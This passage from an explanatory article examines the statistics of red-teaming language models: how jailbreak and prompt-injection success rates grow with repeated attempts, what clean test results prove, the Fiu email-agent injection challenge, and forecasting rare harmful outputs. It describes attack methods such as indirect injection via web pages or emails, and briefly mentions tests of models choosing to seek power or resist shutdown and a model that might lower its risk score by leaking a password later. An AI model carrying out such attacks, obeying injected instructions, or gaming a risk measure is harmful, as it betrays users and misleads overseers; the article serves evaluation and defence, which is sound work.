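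|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to add text to the request | HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Random changes to letters | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Random changes to letters | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Model trained to rewrite the request | HarmBench classifier | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.7% |

Over all 12 combinations, the fitted forecast was wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, and the simple one by 12.04. The paper's introduction gives the fitted forecast's average error as 1.25 points, but the individual errors average 1.66. In half of the combinations the true rate was above 95%, which leaves little room for error. In the other six, the fitted forecast was still more accurate, with a mean error of about 2.5 points, compared with about 17.3 for the simple one.

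Far smaller tests were sometimes enough. In one combination, the forecast for 50 attempts based on ten attempts per request was 93.1%, close to the measured rate of 93.3%. The simple method gave 70.6%. It also seems better to spread a small number of attempts over many requests than to concentrate them on a few. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, the estimate of $\alpha$ was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

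There is reason to be cautious about these forecasts, partly because they may underestimate the risk. The fitted forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two, and the largest error, six points, was an underestimate. The Beta distribution passed a statistical check in nine combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. Feng and colleagues attribute the problems to an excess of requests that almost always or almost never succeed. They also extrapolated only tenfold, from 100 attempts to 1,000. A forecast for a million attempts would depend almost entirely on the shape of the curve near zero, where a small test provides hardly any information.

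The forecast also assumes that attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from failed attempts should do better than one who keeps drawing at random. On the other hand, the formula implies that the ASR always approaches 100%, which needn't be true, because a filter might block some requests every time. Feng and colleagues offer a version in which a share $\pi$ of requests can never succeed and the ASR levels off at $1-\pi$. The judge would also raise more false alarms as attempts increase, and the method would count them as successes.

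### When more attempts change the ranking

Feng and colleagues also found two attacks whose ranking reversed as the number of attempts grew. One used a model trained to add text, and the other changed letters at random. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the trained model had the higher ASR at one attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, ASR was 93% for the random changes and 75% for the trained model, as judged by the HarmBench classifier.

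The fitted parameters explain the reversal. For the trained model, $\alpha$ was 0.16 and $\beta$ was 0.44, which implies an ASR of about 27% at one attempt. With these values, many requests succeed nearly every time and many others almost never do, so repetition adds little. For the random changes, $\alpha$ was 0.37 and $\beta$ was 2.14, which implies an ASR of only about 15% at one attempt, but fewer requests have a chance of success extremely close to zero.

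The same can happen when a buyer compares two models under one attack. If the models have equal attack success rates (ASRs) at one attempt, the one whose failures are concentrated in a few requests is safer against a persistent attacker. It may also be easier to repair, because its developers can see which requests cause the failures.

### Published rates for prompt injection

Some developers now publish prompt-injection results for different numbers of attempts in their system cards, which describe the testing done before a model's release. Anthropic published such results for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, from a test run by the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100.

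If every case had the same 4.7% chance of success per attempt, the success rate would have reached 99% at 100 attempts. The cases must therefore have differed in difficulty. The next table shows two simple models that could explain the results. In one, 37% of cases never succeed and the rest have a 7.5% chance per attempt. The other is a Beta distribution chosen to match the first and last figures.

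| Attempts | Published | Same chance in every case | 37% never succeed, the rest 7.5% per attempt | Beta distribution, $\alpha=0.37$, $\beta=7.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | Not published | 100% | 63% | 84% |

The model with two groups fits slightly better, although three figures are too few to show which explanation is right. At 1,000 attempts, their predictions differ by 21 percentage points. If the first is right, the success rate of the attacks in the test was already near its limit, and only new kinds of attack would raise it further. If the second is right, repeating the same attacks more times would be enough to raise it.

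The type of product can matter even more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

| Use of Opus 4.6 | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Operating a computer through its screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

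All these figures describe the same model, so a company that chose it for a screen-based agent because of the coding result would be badly misled. Even with the added safeguards, attackers with 200 attempts still succeeded in more than half of cases.

Newer models have done much better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports attack success rates in browser use of 80.41% for Opus 4.6 and 0.68% for Mythos Preview, both without added safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes prompt injection as the area of agentic safety where the model had improved most over Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark with 15 attempts.

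| Model | Success rate within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% |

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, and no attack succeeded. Anthropic's later *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

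These are real gains, but each figure applies only to the test that produced it. The 2.0% for Opus 5 isn't directly comparable with the 33.6% for Opus 4.5 at ten attempts, because Gray Swan used different benchmarks. A result of zero in one set of scenarios also doesn't rule out failures in another. OpenAI cautions in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

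One model's results can also differ between tests. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reported the lowest attack success rate yet seen on Gray Swan's benchmark, but on coding and computer-use tests the model scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that the card disclosed such regressions quietly beneath a reassuring headline. A reader who saw only the external benchmark would have missed them.

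It is sometimes unclear what a reported success rate measures. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.41% could be the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, which would be an extremely good result for Fable 5. It could also be the share of all attempts that succeeded, in which case an attacker with 200 attempts might succeed in anywhere from 0.41% to 56% of scenarios, depending on how the successes were spread across scenarios.

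The right number of attempts depends on the attacker. A service that blocks an account after a few suspicious messages may keep the number low. With indirect injection, the attacker can put instructions on one web page and wait. If 1,000 agents read the page, the attacker gets 1,000 attempts without further work.

A rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts is weak evidence of the rate at 1,000 attempts. If all the successes came from 2% of cases that fail easily, the rate would still be 2% at 1,000 attempts. If every case had the same chance of failing, about 0.13% per attempt, the rate would reach 74%. If the chance varied across cases according to a Beta distribution with $\alpha=0.4$ that matches the result at 15 attempts, the rate would be about 45%, but nobody has published the value of $\alpha$ for Opus 5. A second measurement on the same benchmark, at 100 or 200 attempts, would narrow the range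 considerably.

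## What a test with no failures proves

No attack succeeded when Anthropic tested Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. A model that fails in 1% of such scenarios would still produce this result 27% of the time. A test with no failures therefore rules out high failure rates but not low ones, and more independent tests rule out lower rates.

### The rule of three

If a model fails on a share $p$ of prompts, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent prompts without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

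$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. If none produces a failure, the upper bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. For the 129 browser scenarios it is 2.3%, so the browser result is compatible with attacks succeeding in one scenario out of 44, although The Decoder's headline suggested that Opus 5 may have solved the problem. The same model's failure rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0% within 15 attempts, and Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a rate of 0.2% for a single attempt. A model with a 2.0% chance of failing in each scenario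 would pass all 129 about 7% of the time, and one with a 0.2% chance would pass them all 77% of the time.

The bound means that any failure rate above 0.57% would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate is probably near 0.57%. Drug regulation sometimes treats such a bound as an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, when companies learn of a side effect only after a drug goes on sale, regulatory guidance tells them to use the rule of three to say how common it is, which can make a side effect that nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is.

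A model can pass a test with no failures and still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails on average once in 1,000 prompts, it has a 59% chance of getting through the 520-prompt test without a failure. With ten million random uses a day, the same model would fail about 10,000 times daily.

The usual error bar encourages this mistake. Its width depends on $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed failure rate, so it shrinks to nothing when $\hat p$ is zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend two alternatives, Bayesian intervals and the Wilson score interval. For 520 prompts without a failure, a 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.73%. (It is a little wider than the rule of three implies because it allows for errors in both directions.)

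The rule also applies to subgroups, where it is much less reassuring. If a model refuses all 520 AdvBench prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate for bomb-making requests is about 12%, because only 24 of the prompts are of that kind.

### How much a clean result should change a belief

An upper bound doesn't tell a developer how much more confident to be after a clean test. Kaur answers this with a likelihood ratio, using mathematics that is elementary and easy to check. Suppose the model is either unsafe, with a failure rate of $p_u$, or acceptable, with a lower rate of $r\,p_u$. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance that the unsafe model produces it, divided by the chance that the acceptable one does:

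$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-r\,p_u}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by $\Lambda_0$ gives the odds after a test with no failures. Kaur sets $r$ to 0.5, so the acceptable model fails half as often as the unsafe one. With 520 prompts and an unsafe rate of 1%, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.07, which lowers a prior 50% chance that the model is unsafe to 7%. If the unsafe rate is 0.1%, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.77, and the chance falls only to 44%.

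Solving the formula for $n$ gives the number of independent prompts, all without a failure, that a tester needs.

| Aim | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Pass an unsafe model less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
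| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each tenfold drop in the failure rate requires about ten times as many prompts. How far the odds need to fall depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds, and who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay, needs the hundredfold cut. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of the current size can support useful claims about common failures but not about rare, catastrophic ones, for which developers should look for other kinds of evidence. (The next section covers ways to estimate such rates without observing a failure.)

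These figures depend on $r$. The tester needs half as many prompts if the alternative model never fails, and five times as many if it fails 90% as often as the unsafe one. The second row of the table doesn't depend on $r$.

Comparing the failure rates of two models is harder than setting an upper limit on the rate of one. According to Kaur, a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With 520 prompts for each, the chance is 23%.

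### When one failure outweighs a clean result

Kaur also works out the likelihood ratio for exactly one failure in $n$ prompts:

$$\Lambda_1=\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-r\,p_u}\right)^{n-1}$$

The factor $1/r$ is evidence against the model, since an unsafe model is more likely to fail on any given prompt. The rest comes from the prompts the model handled correctly and is evidence in its favour. These are the results for 520 prompts with $r=0.5$.

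| Unsafe rate | Expected failures, unsafe model | Expected failures, acceptable model | Odds after no failures | Odds after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | 2.6 | 13.7 times lower | 6.8 times lower |
| 0.5% | 2.6 | 1.3 | 3.7 times lower | 1.8 times lower |
| 0.1% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 1.3 times lower | 1.5 times higher |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.03 times lower | 1.9 times higher |

Suppose a test of $n$ prompts is used to decide between two possible unsafe rates, $p$ and a lower rate $rp$. When $p$ is below about $\ln(1/r)/(2n(1-r))$, a single failure is stronger evidence for $p$ than a clean result is for $rp$. If the lower rate is half the higher one, this threshold is 1.33 failures per 1,000 prompts for a 520-prompt test and about 7 per million for a 100,000-prompt test.

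Kaur is right that a clean result is the stronger evidence above this rate, but the claim needs care. At twice this rate, a single failure is no evidence either way, and above that it counts in the model's favour. For example, an unsafe model with a 1% failure rate would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts, so one failure is a good sign. This reasoning applies to how often a model fails. If the question is whether it can fail at all, one confirmed failure proves that it can, while a clean result is almost no evidence that it can't.

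### Why a high success rate isn't enough

The same reasoning applies to attacks. Suppose an attack succeeds on a share $q_1$ of unsafe models and a share $q_0$ of safe ones. What a tester learns when it fails depends on how much more often it fails on safe models. Kaur measures this in bits, and one bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe:

$$\text{discrimination}=\log_2\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}$$

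Kaur gives the examples in the first three rows below. The fourth is an addition.

| Success on unsafe models | Success on safe models | Discrimination | Odds if the attack fails | Odds if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 9 times lower | 9 times higher |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits | 1.5 times lower | 1.06 times higher |
| 90% | 90% | 0 bits | No change | No change |
| 30% | 1% | 0.50 bits | 1.4 times lower | 30 times higher |

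The first three attacks each succeed on unsafe models 90% of the time, but a failure by the third doesn't help the tester tell whether a model is safe. The fourth attack usually fails on both safe and unsafe models, so a failure is poor evidence that a model is safe, although a success is good evidence that it is unsafe.

When the unsafe rate is 0.1%, one failed attempt by the first attack provides about as much evidence as 4,400 benchmark prompts with no failures. For rare failures, using a better attack is therefore a much more efficient way to gain evidence than adding more prompts.

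To use this formula, a tester has to know both success rates. Measuring the rate on unsafe models requires a positive control, a reference model known to have the fault. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. The rate on safe models is harder to measure, because someone must first establish that a model is safe. If the model under test can detect the test and behaves better as a result, a failed attack is weaker evidence of safety than the rate measured on the reference model implies.

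A test with no failures can prove little when the attack is weak. In an early version of a test in which models operate a computer through its screen, the attacks never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking (a setting that lets the model reason at length before acting). Anthropic therefore obtained a stronger attacker from Gray Swan, which succeeded on 78.6% of goals within 200 attempts. The published rates for 200 attempts are all multiples of 1/14, so there were probably 14 goals, and the stronger attacker succeeded on 11 of them. Zero successes on 14 goals would give an upper bound of 19% on the success rate. That bound is correct for the old attacker, but it accounts only for chance in which goals were tested. Running the old attacker on 1,000 more goals would have given a tighter bound on its own success rate, not on that of a stronger attacker.

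Medical researchers face the same difficulty. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. A robustness test can likewise produce a clean result because the judge overlooked failures.

### Prompts that aren't independent

All these calculations assume that each prompt is a separate trial. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect, which depends on the number of prompts in each cluster, $m$, and the correlation between results within a cluster, $\rho$:

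$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If the prompts come in clusters of 25 with a within-cluster correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide as much information as about 153 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate from the rule of three would then be 1.9% instead of 0.57%.

Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide and recommends modelling the clusters directly. If failure rates vary between clusters according to a Beta distribution with the same correlation, the upper bound is about 1.2%. The shortcut is too pessimistic here because it corrects the variance of an average, which isn't the same as the chance of seeing no failures. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) makes the general point that a dataset has no single effective sample size. In one of its experiments, 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for estimating the median,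 but about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

Real benchmarks can be far more clustered than this. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests whether language models recommend the right maintenance for industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Results on questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9, so roughly 5,000 questions gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones. Accounting for this increased the margin of error on a model's accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

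AdvBench also contains many near-copies. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that more than 45% of AdvBench's prompts were nearly identical to at least one other. At a looser similarity threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Similar wording doesn't guarantee similar results, so these figures don't give an effective sample size. If that size were 100, a test with no failures would put the upper bound on the unsafe rate at 3%. The near-copies weaken Kaur's claim that AdvBench is large enough to cut the odds tenfold when the unsafe rate is 1%, since that takes 458 independent prompts.

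Sampling several answers to each prompt raises a similar problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't report how many of those were harmful. A reader can therefore estimate the share of prompts that sometimes lead to harmful answers, but not the share of answers that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

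An attack campaign in which an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the response to the last, is one trial, not 100. To get a second trial, someone has to start again with a different expert or random seed and no knowledge of the first attempt. A few such trials are weak evidence when nothing else is known about the attack. Under the formula behind the rule of three, the upper bound on the chance that another campaign would succeed is 95% after one failed campaign, 63% after three, and 26% after ten. A single failed campaign can be strong evidence, but only if the tester knows that similar campaigns usually succeed against unsafe models.

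### Test prompts and real chats

A clean result also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Suppose all 520 prompts are in English, and the model refuses harmful requests in English but complies with them in Spanish. The model will pass no matter how many English prompts the test includes. To extend the bound to real use, a tester needs an assumption about how prompts in real use differ from those in the test. For example, if no type of prompt is more than ten times as common in real use as in the test, the failure rate in real use is at most ten times the rate on the test, so a bound of 0.57% on the test becomes 5.7% in real use.

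Kaur measured how much benchmark prompts differ from ordinary ones by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Kaur used two methods, one comparing the words in the prompts and the other their meaning.

| Comparison | Similarity of words | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
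| Benchmark prompts with real chats | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts were thus more than three times as similar to each other as to real chats. Some of this gap is inevitable because people ask chatbots about many different things. Kaur doesn't report how similar the chats are to each other. On other measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the chats. Still, the results make it hard to treat either benchmark as a sample of ordinary use.

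They don't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks. LMSYS-Chat-1M consists mostly of ordinary conversations, and a good set of attack prompts should differ from those. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

Golchin and Wetter offer indirect evidence that the benchmarks don't resemble real attacks either. Phrases such as "without getting caught" and "steal confidential information" appear repeatedly in AdvBench and HarmBench, whereas someone with bad intentions would normally try to hide them. Their argument is plausible, but they base their view of real attackers on earlier research, not on records of what attackers send.

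### Six thousand failed attacks on an email assistant

A public challenge in 2026 recorded no failures over many more attempts than most benchmarks include. Fernando Irarrázaval describes in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026) giving an AI agent called Fiu an email address and inviting readers of Hacker News, a technology forum, to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. Fiu ran on Opus 4.6, with about 15 lines of instructions telling it to protect the file and ignore commands in emails. The prize eventually reached $1,000. When Willison wrote *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (2026), nobody had obtained the secret in about 6,000 attempts.

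The emails weren't independent trials, since one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. Treating them as independent gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the failure rate. Counting each of the 2,000 senders as one trial raises the bound to 0.15%.

Even that is too generous, because the attacks affected one another. Toolhalla's *Prompt Injection Deployment Boundary Checklist* (2026) recounts that Fiu at first read emails in batches, and obvious attacks made it more suspicious of the other emails in the batch. After a few hundred attacks it began to skip emails, and at around the 500th it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. By then, Fiu was much warier of subtle attacks than it would be with a normal inbox. Irarrázaval later had Fiu read each email separately, deleted its memory files and reran earlier messages, which should have removed much of this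 problem.

The rules also kept the attackers weak. According to HackMyClaw (2026), the challenge's website, attackers could use only email and couldn't send messages automatically in bulk. Fiu checked its inbox every three hours and didn't reply unless an attack worked, so attackers couldn't tell which attempts had nearly worked and improve them. Irarrázaval considers a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the agent more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once.

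Attackers with better information have done better against similar models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. The attackers could see the conversation in which their text would appear and watch how the agent responded. Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Fiu's model, was the most robust, but 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on it succeeded. At that rate, 6,000 attempts would produce about 30 successes.

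The competition also shows why a clean result on a single goal is weak evidence about a model. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded on only 13 of the 37 goals and failed on the other 24, despite an average of more than 300 attempts per goal. Irarrázaval's challenge had one goal, one agent and one set of instructions, so it could easily have been one of the hard cases. Skill was also unevenly spread among participants. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across several goals and models with only small changes, and four of the five each came from a single person. Two thousand participants may therefore include very few whose failure is strong evidence that a model is robust.

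Gray Swan tested Opus 4.6 itself, using attacks selected because they had worked on several models. Anthropic reports a success rate of 14.8% within 100 attempts when the model used tools, and 21.7% with extended thinking. These results are compatible with the challenge's because the attacks were stronger and the tasks were different.

The challenge does support the narrower claim that a similar assistant running on Opus 4.6 would likely withstand nearly all one-off emails from amateurs who get no feedback. Many real attacks are probably of that kind. Willison sees the result as a sign that developers' efforts to train models against injection are working, but he still would not deploy a system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

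Testing the same 6,000 emails on a weaker model as a control would have made the result more informative. Irarrázaval says he would also like to test weaker models. If the emails had made a weaker model leak the secret many times, their failure against Opus 4.6 would be good evidence that Opus 4.6 is more robust. If they had failed against the weaker model too, the most likely explanation would be that the emails were poor attacks.

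## Estimating failures too rare to see in testing

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion takes about 3 billion independent prompts without a failure. No ordinary test is that large, yet the most popular chatbots receive billions of prompts a day. Testers can estimate such low rates from much smaller samples by measuring how close each prompt comes to causing a failure and extrapolating, or by making failures artificially common and correcting for this.

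### Prompts that only look safe

A prompt that gets a refusal on the first attempt may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT to five open-weight models, without any jailbreak. For each request, they collected one answer with the model always choosing the most probable next word, then sampled 10,000 more. The table gives the share of requests with at least one answer the judge marked as harmful.

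| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these may be false alarms by the judge. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of requests. The judge's false-alarm rate must therefore have been lower than that on Olmo-3-7B, though perhaps not on the other models.

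One answer shows only whether the model failed that time. The elicitation probability is the chance that a single sampled answer to a prompt shows the failure being tested for. It can distinguish a prompt that causes the failure once in 100 attempts from one that causes it once in a million.

### Three measures of risk at scale

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure elicitation probabilities on a small set of prompts and use them to forecast what will happen on a much larger set. If $n$ prompts arrive in deployment with elicitation probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, there are three quantities to forecast:

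- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the prompts, $\max_i p_i$.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold $\tau$.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each prompt once, $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$.

The average failure rate across prompts and the failure rate of the worst prompt can differ greatly. Suppose two services each receive 10,000 prompts. In service A, one prompt fails half the time and the others never fail. In service B, every prompt fails once in 10,000 attempts.

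| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 50% | 0.01% |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 10% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Aggregate risk | 50% | 63% |

A developer could fix service A by finding the one bad prompt. Service B has no bad prompt to find, but it is more likely to produce a failure.

### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

All three measures depend on the upper tail of the elicitation probabilities. Let $Q_p(n)$ be the value that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. A test of 1,000 prompts gives a rough estimate of $Q_p(1{,}000)$ but no direct information about $Q_p(100{,}000)$.

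Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability into a score:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$ and has no upper or lower limit, so every point on a line drawn through the scores corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1. A $p$ of 0.1% gives a score of −1.93, 10% gives −0.83 and 90% gives 2.25.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, explains why a line might fit. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel type, for which the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score, $S(\psi)$, is close to a straight line for high scores:

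$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ by ordinary least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ and solving for the score gives the forecast:

$$Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad Q_p(n)=e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

(In the paper's version of the first formula, $b$ has the wrong sign.)

For example, suppose a tester measures 999 prompts. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, the tenth riskiest has 0.01%, and the eight between them lie on the line that joins the two. The method treats the riskiest as a 1-in-1,000 prompt and the tenth as a 1-in-100 prompt. Their scores are −1.933 and −2.220, which gives $a=-8.004$ and $b=-22.38$. The method then forecasts that the riskiest of 100,000 prompts will have a score of −1.36, which is an elicitation probability of 2.1%.

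| Number of prompts | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 5.4% |
| 10 million | 11% |
| 1 billion | 29% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log p$ by three-quarters, which is why Jones and colleagues describe the relationship as a power law.

The same line gives the other two measures. About one prompt in 6.6 million would have an elicitation probability above 10%. In a deployment of 100,000 prompts, the riskiest 1% alone would have about a 42% chance of producing at least one failure, although the forecast for the worst prompt is only 2.1%. An ordinary test would give little warning, because sampling one answer to each of the ten riskiest test prompts would have only a 0.3% chance of producing a failure.

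### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers split these into small test sets and larger sets that simulated deployment, and made forecasts for two Claude models and their two base models.

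Their forecasts of the worst-query risk among 90,000 prompts, made from only 900, were within one order of magnitude of the truth in 86% of cases, and in 72% across all combinations of test size and deployment size. They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so typical prompts largely determine the shape of the tail. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude.

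| Measure | Straight-line forecast | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, so if the forecast is 1 in 1,000, the true value would be 1 in 20 or 1 in 50,000. A forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. The straight-line method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

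Most of these forecasts estimated the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing the harmful information. Researchers can calculate this probability exactly without sampling any answers, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a keyword. In three-quarters of the cases where no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 50% but a deployment prompt did, the forecast was also above 50%.

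The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether an AI system would seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The 100,000 prompts here were system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives an assistant. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When no test prompt had a probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the gap narrowed, with average errors of 0.14 for the method and 0.18 for the baseline.

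A third experiment used forecasts to decide whether a large or a small model would be better at writing attacks for the same cost. The forecasts were right 63% of the time overall, and 79% when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives only the more favourable figure in both cases.

### Where the line goes wrong

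The forecast requires test prompts and deployment prompts to come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test from past traffic or a small trial release. They also assume that attackers don't adapt. An attacker who studies each refusal and improves the next prompt is no longer drawing from the test distribution, so the forecast doesn't apply.

An outside test shows the method can fail even without adaptive attackers. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts labeled toxic in a public collection, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 for a deployment only eight times the size of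 the test.

They divide the forecast error into three parts. One is noise from the choice of test prompts. With ten scores, this noise makes the forecast too high on average, because the method treats the top score in a test of 999 prompts as a 1-in-1,000 event when it is typically rarer, so the line rises too steeply. This may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Another is curvature. When the true tail bends away from the line, the forecast can be too high or too low.

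The remaining part arises when deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks, which makes the forecast too low. Suppose the model nearly always fails on one kind of prompt, which makes up one in 10,000. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including no prompts of this kind, while a deployment of 100,000 would include about ten. A better formula can't fix this if the model's scores on common prompts carry no information about its scores on the rare kind.

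Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model itself so that its highest scores lie closer to the line, and block changes that would make it riskier. In a game where a model had to protect a password, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced it about threefold. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They found no such leaks when they sampled longer replies.

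### Sampling from a less safe model

The forecasts require the elicitation probability of each test prompt, which takes many samples to measure when it is small. If a prompt causes a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 95% chance that 500 sampled answers will include no harmful ones.

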